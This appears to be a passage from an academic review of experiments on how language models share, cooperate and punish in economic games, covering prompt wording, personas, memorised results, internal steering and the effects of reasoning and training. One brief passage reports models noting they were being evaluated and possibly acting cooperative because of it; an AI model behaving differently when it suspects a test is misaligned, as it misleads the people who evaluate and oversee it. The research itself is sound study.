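Henry (2024), in *Prompting Fairness*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo play 101 rounds of the dictator game, 70 of them as the dictator with 100 dollars to divide. The model gave 50 dollars in 56 of those 70 rounds. The exceptions came after Henry gave it a persona, either a human-resources executive in a city or a rancher in the country, and described the recipient as needy or as a millionaire. The executive gave the needy recipient 50 dollars every time, while the rancher once gave 80 and once everything. Millionaires received less than 50 dollars in 14 of 20 rounds. (These counts are approximate, since they add up to 16 exceptions rather than 14.) When Henry asked whether the recipient's wealth had affected the decision, the model answered no under both personas.

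These changes don't show that the model's fairness was just a product of the prompt's wording, because many people would also give less to a millionaire, and a dislike of inequality is one reason to do so. A test of wording should rephrase the prompt without changing the situation it describes.

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test. They wrote ten neutral versions of a request to divide a sum with another participant and ran each version ten times per condition. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. They varied the amount, the unit or the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Four of the eight system prompts were empty or very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the other four came from the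 commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

Most of the models typically gave half, whatever the system prompt, amount or unit. The short system prompts had little effect, except on Mistral's Mixtral, but some of the long ones had a larger effect. DeepSeek's prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models markedly more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. Einwiller and colleagues report these shifts in plots and words, without numerical effect sizes. They also contradict themselves about Llama, listing it both among the models that became more generous and among those whose splits did not change significantly.

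A long chatbot prompt describes a job serving someone else, which may make claiming half the money seem out of place for the model. That would explain why the shifts went towards giving more. This is a guess, but it fits Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, in which the large Llama model gave away nearly everything when it played for itself.

Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", a difference that no fairness norm explains. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. However, the DeepSeek and Claude models hardly departed from an even split under any of the changes, so erratic giving is a fault of particular models, not of language models in general. Some of the erratic results may also be measurement errors, because each model converted its own written answers into numbers and could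 have misread them.

The answer format also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues replaced open answers with a menu of 21 options, the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons (four models in five roles). This count slightly overstates the problem. GPT-4o always named 1 dollar as the lowest offer it would accept, but the menu went in steps of 5 dollars, so its answer had to change. And when a model gives the same number every time, even a very small shift is significant. When Wang and colleagues instead gave the models personas, answers changed in 36 per cent of comparisons. The minimum acceptable offer changed most often (52 per cent) and public-goods contributions least often (12.5 per cent), so personas affect a model's willingness to refuse unfair offers more than its willingness to contribute.

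Bin Tareaf separated changes of form, such as presenting a persona as a table instead of a sentence, from changes of content, such as making the persona selfish. Changes of form had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content in 56 of 111. Most of the instability in his small models therefore came from changes of content. But some changes of form had large effects. Listing the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B.

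Human players also respond to instructions. Most dictators in Hoffman, McCabe and Smith's experiment gave nothing once they knew that nobody could see their choice. A norm can depend on facts about the situation, such as whether anyone can see the choice. The order in which a prompt lists two options is not such a fact, so a model whose cooperation depends on it gives little evidence of a norm in that game, even if its choices look fair on average.

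The best way to answer the objection that results depend on the prompt's wording is to vary the game many times and look for one preference that accounts for all the answers. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes a study by Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen in which GPT-4o played ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas in 50 sessions of 18 scenarios each. The estimated weight on being ahead (b) was 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, and the estimated weight on being behind (a) was 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people. The paper describes these results as robust to changes in stakes and wording.

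GPT-4o split the money evenly in Wang and colleagues' dictator game, which implies a b of at least 0.5 and so agrees with the estimate of b. However, its behaviour as a responder in the same study conflicts with the estimate of a. A responder with an a of 0.18 should refuse anything below about 13 dollars out of 100, but GPT-4o was willing to accept 1 dollar. The comparison is inexact because Lu and colleagues' model of preferences also includes a term for Kantian morality. Still, GPT-4o was generous in both studies, while its tolerance of unfair offers seems to depend on how the experimenter asks.

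In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) found that dictator gifts vary with the model and the prompt in no clear pattern. This is a good reason not to attribute a single norm to all language models, but it is compatible with Einwiller and colleagues' finding that some models split evenly fairly consistently.

### Playing an assigned role

Some experiments use the prompt to assign the model a motive. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo play the dictator game in roles such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader. On average, it gave away 44 per cent in altruistic roles, 38 per cent in cooperative ones, 5 per cent in selfish ones and 3 per cent in competitive ones. In a control group with blank or neutral roles, it gave 18 per cent.

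These results show that the model can choose an amount of money that fits a described character, but not what it would do without the description. Suppose one model shares evenly by default and another keeps everything. Both could give half when told to be a philanthropist and nothing when told to be a ruthless trader, so these responses would not reveal which model was which.

The prompt told every player, including those in the control group, that the object was to earn money for itself. This is probably one reason GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 18 per cent here and about 45 per cent in Henry's experiment. In any study that asks a model to maximise its payoff, a model that keeps everything may only be following that instruction.

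Phelps and Russell overstate the role of the prompt when they argue that a model has no character of its own, and that the familiar helpful assistant is just one of many characters it can take on, usually called up by hidden text in the prompt. Einwiller and colleagues' models mostly split evenly even when the system prompt was empty, and developers train the assistant's habits into the model as well as describing them in text. One sentence in the prompt can override this default, but the default still matters when the prompt has no such sentence.

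Giving a model a goal can be informative when the model doesn't follow it. In Polachek and colleagues' study, three models made higher offers even when their instructions gave reasons for low ones. Whatever led to the higher offers was strong enough to outweigh some of the prompt's influence.

### Remembered experiments

A model might split money evenly because it has read that people do. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg make a general version of this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), where "data leakage" means that the experiment and its results were already in the training text. They were disputing a claim that groups of models can develop shared conventions, but the same doubt applies to fairness. In the standard game, a model with a habit of sharing will make the same offers as one that repeats the published average.

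Bin Tareaf tested the simplest version of the objection by asking his twelve models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment. A model's ability to name the experiment did not predict any of its behaviour. This makes it less likely that models play fairly because they recognise a famous game, but they could still be reproducing patterns from their training text without being able to name the source.

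A better test changes the payoffs so that the remembered result no longer makes sense. In his ultimatum game with 40 points for refusing, most models failed to adjust properly. He also changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating paid more than defecting in every round, including the last. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. Neither selfishness nor fairness explains this, because defecting lowered its own payoff and betrayed a partner who had cooperated. It probably defected because it had learned that players defect at the end. Three of the ten models he could compare behaved similarly.

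This makes the last-round behaviour in Affonso's experiment harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in round ten, which may have come from reasoning that its partner could no longer retaliate or from following the textbook account of how such games end. Both lead to the same choice in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers can also attribute a result to recall too quickly, as Bin Tareaf did with a game in which 24 agents tried to agree on one of ten names. Six of his models settled on a name at the earliest point his measure could detect. In the five whose records he had kept, all of the first 20 pairs matched on the first name in the list. He first took this as a sign that the models were reproducing a known result, but all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, the five models still agreed on the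 same name, but needed between 75 and 129 interactions instead of 50. They shared a preference for a particular name, and the common order had made agreement faster.

"Half" could be a shared default of this sort. DeepSeek-V3 gave half in the public-goods game, and it also usually chose half in Wang and colleagues' gambling game, which had no partner. The player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, earns money for each one and loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Opening k boxes earns k with a probability of (100 − k)/100, so the expected winnings are highest at 50 boxes. DeepSeek's choice may therefore reflect a correct calculation or a habit of answering "half" to questions about how much.

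Disguising the game gives mixed results. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favour equal splits in games like the dictator game, with an estimated dislike of inequality above the usual human level. When the researchers hid the social context, the models shifted towards keeping more for themselves. This would be expected if the models were reciting known results, because the disguise removes the cue. It would also be expected if they had a fairness norm, because the norm concerns other people and the disguise makes the other person harder to see. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, where the other participant stayed visible, most models still split evenly when litres of water or kilograms of rice replaced the money.

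Models thus still split fairly when the game is disguised, at least superficially, which suggests that the behavior doesn't depend on the vocabulary of economics. Human writing is full of people dividing food, rent and inheritances, and a habit of fair splitting learned from it would count as an inherited norm even though it comes from text. But such a norm is hard to distinguish from a habit of just saying "half".

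Wang and colleagues varied how much a gift was worth to the recipient by having each model divide 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, at different exchange rates between points and payoffs. They scored the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means a single fixed preference could explain all 25. The four models scored between 0.968 and 0.999, at or above the human averages of 0.860 to 0.967 from comparable experiments. When the researchers put all 25 questions into one prompt, Llama's score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889, while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's stayed near 1.

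A high score shows that a player's choices are consistent, but does not show that they are fair. A player who always keeps everything scores 1, and so does one who always gives half, whatever the exchange rate. Distinguishing a habit of giving half from a dislike of inequality requires looking at the gifts themselves. Suppose each dollar given is worth k dollars to the recipient. Giving a dollar costs the dictator 1 and reduces their lead over the recipient by 1 + k, so by the Fehr-Schmidt formula it is worthwhile only if b is above 1/(1 + k). If it is, a dictator with $100 gives 100/(1 + k) dollars, which makes the payoffs equal. The table compares the two kinds of player, using the b of 0.67 that Lu and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o.

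| Value of each dollar to the recipient | Gift from a habit of giving half | Gift from inequality aversion, b = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 50 | 0 |
| 1 dollar | 50 | 50 |
| 4 dollars | 50 | 20 |

A model that gave 50 in all three versions of the game would have learned to associate a word in the prompt with that amount, while one that gave 0, 50 and 20 would be responding to what each player ends up with. Most studies run only the standard version, in which both models would give 50.

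### Money the model cannot keep

Unlike a person, a model loses nothing when it gives away 5 dollars, and it cannot spend what it keeps. Einwiller and colleagues list this absence of self-interest among the possible reasons for even splits, along with "half" being a safe answer.

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (2023), Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tried to make the stakes more real by having OpenAI's models play for tokens that pay for the use of the models themselves. This probably gave the models nothing to lose, since running a model more often does not obviously benefit it. A check they ran first is more useful. Each model chose its own payoff from a range, with nobody else affected, and only the most advanced model chose the maximum in most trials (92 per cent). That model was also the most generous dictator, sharing about as much as people do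 with each other.

This check, which most studies of giving omit, gives "cost" a modest meaning that does not depend on feelings or possessions. If a model reliably takes more when nobody else is involved and less when sharing is possible, then the other player's interests changed its choice, and the difference between the two amounts is what it gave up. If it doesn't take more even when alone, its gifts mean very little. Qwen3 8B appears to be such a case, since it accepted 10 points in Bin Tareaf's experiment when refusing would have earned it 40.

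Giving would be a greater sacrifice for a model if it led to an outcome that the model works to avoid. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online essay, describes an experiment on whether models try harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Standard tests of mathematics, science and programming couldn't show this, because even a heavy-handed instruction to try harder did not raise the scores, and the models seemed to be doing their best already. The experiment therefore used writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, where the instruction did improve the results. If a model wrote better essays to earn money for itself in a game and then gave that money away, its gift would be closer to a sacrifice made by a person than anything in the dictator experiments.

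Unlike a reward in task-reward training, the payoff in an ordinary experiment does not change the model. Some researchers still tell models that they will receive money, as a human player would. Wang and colleagues recommend this to keep experiments comparable, but expect it to matter little. When they removed the imaginary payment, their models' choices did not become substantially more or less consistent, though they did not test this in the games of giving and punishing.

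Rejecting a low offer is a form of costly punishment, but a model that turns down 2 dollars out of 10 loses nothing because the stakes aren't real. Its refusal amounts to a judgment about what a player who would bear the loss should do. This is still evidence about a norm, since people also express norms by saying what others should put up with. But it is weaker evidence than a human refusal, which shows that the norm can outweigh an actual loss.

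The objection that the stakes are unreal does not affect all the results equally. If models lose nothing by punishing, they should punish more readily than people do, and even people reject more offers when the money is imaginary, as Cameron found in Indonesia. Yet several models, including GPT-4o, rarely refuse or punish. Unreal stakes cannot explain this reluctance and, if anything, make it more striking. They could easily explain generosity, because giving away imaginary money is easy, as it apparently was for Forsythe and colleagues' unpaid dictators. The evidence that models lack much of the punishing side of the human norm is therefore firmer than the evidence that they have the sharing side.

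### Changing gifts from inside the model

If a model has a norm, something inside it should produce fair choices across different games and wordings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for such a mechanism in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model two dictator prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave 49.1 per cent when called generous and 22.1 per cent when called selfish. With neither word in the prompt it gave 46.4 per cent, so its default was close to what it gave when called generous.

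Each of the model's 32 layers turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, which is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable. In each layer, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the list for the selfish prompt from the list for the generous one and scored every feature by how closely its direction matched the difference. They kept features that scored highly, with the same sign, in the original pair of prompts and in eight variations with other sums and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". The top 2,048 made up 0.024 per cent of all features and were most common around layer 20. Some made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, and others favoured "zero" and "minimal".

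They then changed the features while the model was running. In the first experiment, they used the generous prompt but replaced the features' activity with values recorded under the selfish prompt, and vice versa. The gifts moved strongly towards those made under the other prompt. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems than on simpler judgments. Replacing only these under the generous prompt lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, or 38 per cent of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number of features chosen at random from the rest lowered it by 0.6 points.

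In the second experiment, they used the neutral prompt. They combined the differences in feature activity into one vector f per layer and added a multiple of it to the layer's list of numbers h:

h′ = h + αf

A positive α moved the gifts towards an even split, and a negative one moved them towards zero. The same vectors, computed only from the dictator game, also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model handed over 16.4 per cent of its money without intervention, 43.2 per cent with α at 1, and 2.8 per cent with α at −1. Ultimatum offers and public-goods contributions also moved in the expected directions.

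The lowest offer the model would accept as a responder also rose when α was positive. Pure generosity should have lowered it, because a responder who accepts less leaves more for the other player. The vector therefore seems closer to a concern for equal division than to generosity. But the fairer answer was a larger number in all of these games, so a vector that only made larger numbers more likely would produce the same pattern.

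Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the vector just pushes the model towards larger numbers. They applied it to three short puzzles with numerical answers, and the answers hardly changed. This is some evidence against such a push, but the answer to a puzzle with one correct solution is harder to shift than the answer to an open question about money. A better check would be to ask the model how much it would keep, because the fairer answer would then be the smaller number.

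The transfer between games is the best evidence so far that at least one model's fair answers share something internally. This makes it less likely that the model memorised a separate answer for each game. Cook and colleagues also used control vectors, a similar technique, to move models towards keeping more money, so the possibility is not limited to Llama.

These results do not establish that Llama has a stable disposition to be fair. Zhang and colleagues found the features by comparing an instruction to be generous with an instruction to be selfish, so the model may use these features to play a role. Their two interventions show that changing the features is enough to change the gifts, but not that the model needs them to give 46.4 per cent under a neutral prompt. Testing that would require switching the features off and seeing whether the gifts fall. If the features also stayed equally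 active across Einwiller and colleagues' ten neutral wordings, and their activity predicted how much the model gave each time, they would look much more like a disposition and less like just a way to change the answer.

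## What step-by-step reasoning does to giving and punishing

Zhang and colleagues changed Llama's gifts by altering its internal activity while it ran. A much simpler intervention is to have a model write out some reasoning before it answers. In one public-goods game, GPT-4o nearly always contributed without this step but usually kept its money with it. Released reasoning models combine written reasoning with task-reward training, so finding out how that training affects fairness requires separating its effect from that of the written reasoning.

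### Asking GPT-4o to think first

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) placed GPT-4o in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and either kept them all or put them all in a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Contributing 100 points therefore returned 50 to the contributor (m = 0.5). Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times.

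When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials. Having it list five or six reasoning steps first cut contributions by about 60 per cent, and 15 steps cut them only slightly further, to 33 per cent of trials. Li and Shirado also had the model answer, then told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and answer again. This lowered contributions by 57.7 per cent, to roughly 40 per cent of trials.

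GPT-4o was not prompted to earn as many points as possible, but in one five-step trial it adopted a selfish objective on its own. It clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and protecting its self-interest.

Two details of the method could have exaggerated the effect. First, the step-by-step answers had to follow a structured format, while the direct answers were plain text. But contributions fell about as much with reflection, where the answers were also plain text. Second, contributing was always Option A, and Bin Tareaf found that the order of options can matter a great deal. A preference for the first option could explain some of the 96 per cent, though GPT-4o chose Option B in 87 of 100 trials of another game in the same study.

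The game was also not clearly limited to a single round. The Li and Shirado prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so even a selfish player might have contributed in case the group met again.

The paper's title comes from an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who found that people who decided quickly in a public-goods game contributed more than people who took their time. They concluded that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they reflect. Later studies had mixed results. Capraro and Cococcioni, for example, found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish, while a meta-analysis by Rand supported the original idea. The similarity between models and people therefore rests on a disputed human finding. Also, a model that answers directly is only omitting intermediate text, not working under time pressure.

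### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from five developers in six games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200. In one of their two punishment games, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In the other, it sees one player take points from another and can punish the taker on the same terms.

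The table gives the results as percentages, with the ordinary model's result before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it. The first column is the average share given away, the fourth is the lowest share the model would accept as a responder, and the others show how often it cooperated or punished in 100 trials.

| Models | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished own partner | Punished for someone else |
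|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

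The reasoning model gave and cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the public-goods game, Claude's contributions fell by 6 points with extended thinking, while Gemini's fell by 98. DeepSeek-V3 fits poorly with the idea that models are generous until they reason, because it cooperated in only 3 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 public-goods games without any reasoning. It gave half in the dictator game and had contributed half in Wang and colleagues' public-goods game. In this public-goods game it had to contribute everything or nothing, so a habit of answering "half" could not lead it to cooperate.

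Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models also enforce norms less, which holds for the OpenAI, Google and Qwen pairs. But the lowest ultimatum offer DeepSeek-R1 would accept was more than twice V3's, and both R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished on someone else's behalf in every trial.

These results also change the earlier impression that models share but rarely punish. In the groups that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied, most ordinary models seldom met a free-rider. Here, every model faced a player who had behaved badly, punishment was cheap, and four of the five ordinary models punished almost every time.

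GPT-4o was the exception. It nearly always punished on someone else's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. The Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot explain this. Punishing its own partner costs 6 points and narrows the partner's lead from 150 to 126, which is worthwhile if a is above 0.25. Punishing for someone else is worthwhile only if 12a + 3b is above 6. A player who punishes only for someone else would therefore need a b above 1, which means it would throw away its own money just to be less far ahead. GPT-4o seems instead to follow a norm that protects other people but not itself, which also fits its readiness to accept 1 dollar out of 100.

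### Ten rounds together

Li and Shirado also formed groups of four agents with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, and had them play the public-goods game for ten rounds with 100 new points each round. On average, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups earned 740.

These figures only make sense as the whole group's gain on top of the points it was given. Each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the group's total, so 40 contributions can add at most 4,000. Including the original points, each member finished with about 1,983 points in an all-GPT-4o group and about 1,185 in an all-o1 group. The cooperative groups ended up two thirds richer, which is a large difference but much smaller than the fivefold difference in the raw totals.

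In groups that mixed o1 and GPT-4o agents, the o1 agents earned more, at least in the early rounds, because a player who keeps 100 points always ends the round 100 points ahead of one who contributes them. (Switching from contributing to keeping gains a player only 50 points.) GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1 contributed slightly more than it did among its own copies. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate began at 57.5 per cent and fell below 50. A few reasoning agents can thus lower cooperation among agents that don't reason step by step, much as free-riders do in human groups.

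### Separating deliberation from training

GPT-4o's weights, or parameters, were the same with and without reasoning steps, so deliberation alone can lower cooperation. It follows that the gap between a released reasoning model and an ordinary one cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The public-goods results make this concrete:

o1 − GPT-4o = (GPT-4o with 15 steps − GPT-4o) + (o1 − GPT-4o with 15 steps)

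−76 = −63 − 13

Prompting can reproduce 63 of the 76 percentage points that separate GPT-4o from o1. This does not show that deliberation accounts for 63 points of the gap or that reinforcement learning accounts for the other 13, because the two models may differ in other ways and o1's own reasoning is not a list of 15 steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because extended thinking can be turned on or off in the same model, which appears to be true of Qwen3-30B too. With reasoning on, contributions fell by 6 percentage points in one model and 64 in the other. Training could still affect these results, because the developers had already trained both models to reason, and that training may have shaped the conclusions the models reach.

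Liu and colleagues ran a broader test, using seven open models with and without written reasoning. When the models could see no past rounds, each round was in effect a separate one-shot game. For the public-goods game without reasoning, the paper reports rewards, which can be converted to contribution rates because the average reward is 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. The table compares these rates with those under reasoning, in per cent.

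| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 3 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 94 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 |

The two Llama models show the same drop as GPT-4o, but larger. Reasoning also lowered the rewards of all seven models in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, cooperation had less room to fall because most of the models barely cooperated even when they answered directly, and Mistral cooperated more with reasoning than without.

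More reasoning sometimes increases giving. In an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning-effort settings. In Liu and colleagues' repeated public-goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed nothing at most memory lengths without reasoning, but contributed about half the time or more with it.

### Newer reasoning models

Li and Shirado tested models that are now old, and later results are less one-sided. Affonso found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5 per cent in its thinking version. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only half a percentage point. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did.

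These gaps may be small partly because the ordinary versions also wrote a few words of explanation in most rounds. The comparison was therefore between a little reasoning and a lot, and most of GPT-4o's drop came with the first few steps. The games also ran for several rounds, which gives a player that thinks ahead a reason to cooperate.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 42.9 per cent. Among newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 and Gemini 3 52.3. The reasoning models were thus at least roughly as cooperative as their predecessors.

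These averages depend heavily on the scripted partners. Some were generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the other player cooperating while earning more than that player. The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones, so they were not uniformly generous or selfish.

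The models differed more clearly in the last round. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated when told that the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the facial expressions it was shown. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning alone does not determine whether a model stays fair when its partner can no longer respond.

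De Melo and colleagues warn that the older and newer models also differ in size, data, preference training and safety training. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask this of the older ones in the main runs. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they recommend switching it on and off in a single model, ideally with several levels in between.

### What the reasoning changes

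The simplest explanation for lower cooperation is that reasoning helps a model work out which choice benefits it most. A model that answers at once may overlook that contributing to the pool lowers its own score. De Melo and colleagues found support for the idea that reasoning models calculate better in a "harmony game", where cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer reasoning models did so every time.

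Selfish calculation does not fully explain how models behave when they reason. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the pool, yet it paid to punish on someone else's behalf in every trial. Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points, although the return on each point was the same. In Liu and colleagues' long trust game, where the models could see 80 past rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning but only 6.9 per cent of the time with it. Its average reward fell from 10.0 to 5.7, a loss that sound selfish calculation would have prevented.

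Another possibility is that a reasoning model treats the game as a textbook exercise. A game with points, simultaneous choices and options labelled A and B resembles a problem from a game theory course, where the standard solution to the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. But the best-known results for the dictator and ultimatum games are about what people do. R1's average gift of 28 per cent matches the human average, and its minimum of 22 per cent is close to the level below which people reject most offers. The similarity may be coincidental, but a selfish calculation would not produce these figures.

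In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything themselves, and unconditional cooperation was better than any trading strategy. The environment had no market, but OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini still wrote about trading in their private reasoning. This reasoning looks more like a familiar strategic script applied in the wrong place than an accurate calculation.

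Written reasoning is only partial evidence of what drives a choice. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) examined GLM 5.3's full reasoning when its actions were public. In most settings, its behaviour changed mainly in responses that named the relevant motive, such as reputation. But in another choice, GLM 5.3 treated one partner differently without clearly giving the reason. The models also wrote fairly often that they were being evaluated. This fits the textbook explanation, although a model that suspects a test might equally try to look cooperative.

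Training for reasoning may instead have made the models less inclined to share, even when they answer directly. Li and Shirado suggest something similar, that preference training makes models generous while reasoning methods carry over a win-or-lose outlook from competitive settings such as poker and exam-like benchmarks. But GPT-4o cooperated less when it was only asked to write out its steps, with no further training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B also cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma when thinking was off, although their developers had trained them to reason. Their fairness apparently survived that training in their direct answers, though it may have been stronger before.

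Reasoning might also make a model more pessimistic about others. In the dictator game there is nobody whose choice the model has to predict, and o1 still gave 42 per cent there while cooperating in only 16 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows how one player could do both. Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, cooperating is better only if

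p(300b − 100) > (1 − p)(100 + 300a)

A player whose a and b are both 0.6 splits a dictator's sum evenly, but cooperates here only if p is above 0.78. If reasoning lowered the estimate of p from 0.9 to 0.7 in a model with these values, the model would defect without any change in the weight it gives fairness. Newer models often cooperate with generous partners, which also fits this explanation.

Three tests would help tell these explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a reasoning model that cooperates little in the standard game.

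| Explanation | Everyday story without points or lettered options | Partner has already cooperated | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish calculation | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |
| Textbook exercise | Recovers | Stays low | Recovers |
| Changed disposition | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Pessimism about others | Stays low | Recovers | Recovers |

More than one explanation may apply to the same model, so a partial recovery would also be informative. The last test requires a version of the model from just before its reasoning training, because cooperation may have fallen during that training even if it still looks high afterward.

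## What changes between a base model and its trained versions

Developers of commercial models rarely publish the versions from before each stage of training. Several developers of open models do, so researchers can run the same game on a base model and its later versions. Each saved version is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints of one model share the same size, architecture and nearly all of their text-prediction training, which may not be true of GPT-4o and o1. If contributions in a public-goods game fall from one checkpoint to the next, the training between them must be the cause, though it may have changed how the model answers questions as well as what it favours.

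### Seven families of models

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 21 checkpoints from seven families of open models with 1.7 to about 8 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after a further stage of training. That stage was preference training in six families and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in the seventh, DeepSeekMath.

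Copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in each of seven games. As in *The Memory Curse*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, the prompt stated a 99 per cent chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal. The model saw either the last 2 rounds or the last 40, wrote a short reason and then chose a labelled option.

In the public-goods game, three or five players each had one unit to contribute or keep, and m ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. Purely selfish players could sustain full cooperation in every one of these settings. In a group of n, a player who stops contributing gains 1 − m at once, but loses nm − 1 in every later round if the others then stop for good. Contributing is the better choice whenever the chance of another round, q, satisfies

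q ≥ (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m)

The most demanding case, three players with an m of 0.4, needs a q of only 0.75. High contributions in this experiment therefore don't prove fairness. Low contributions leave everyone poorer, so they don't prove shrewd selfishness either.

The table shows how often players cooperated when they could see 40 rounds and the payoffs favoured cooperation most. The last row uses a different scale, explained below.

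| Game | Cooperating means | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contributing a unit | 59.8 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Common pool | Taking less of a shared resource | 68.0 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Donation | Paying to benefit two others | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Volunteer | Paying for something all receive | 80.6 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Assurance | Joining a project that needs enough members | 87.2 | 80.8 | 85.2 |
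| Traveler's dilemma | Claiming a high amount (0 to 100) | 39.6 | 67.2 | 62.6 |

The trained versions cooperated less than the base models in the first five games and in a trust game. In the public-goods game, nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, which lowered contributions by 16.6 points. The next stage lowered them by one more. Lower contributions reduced the groups' earnings. In a group of three with an m of 0.8, a player earns 1.84 units a round if 60 per cent of units go into the pool, and 1.60 if 43 per cent do.

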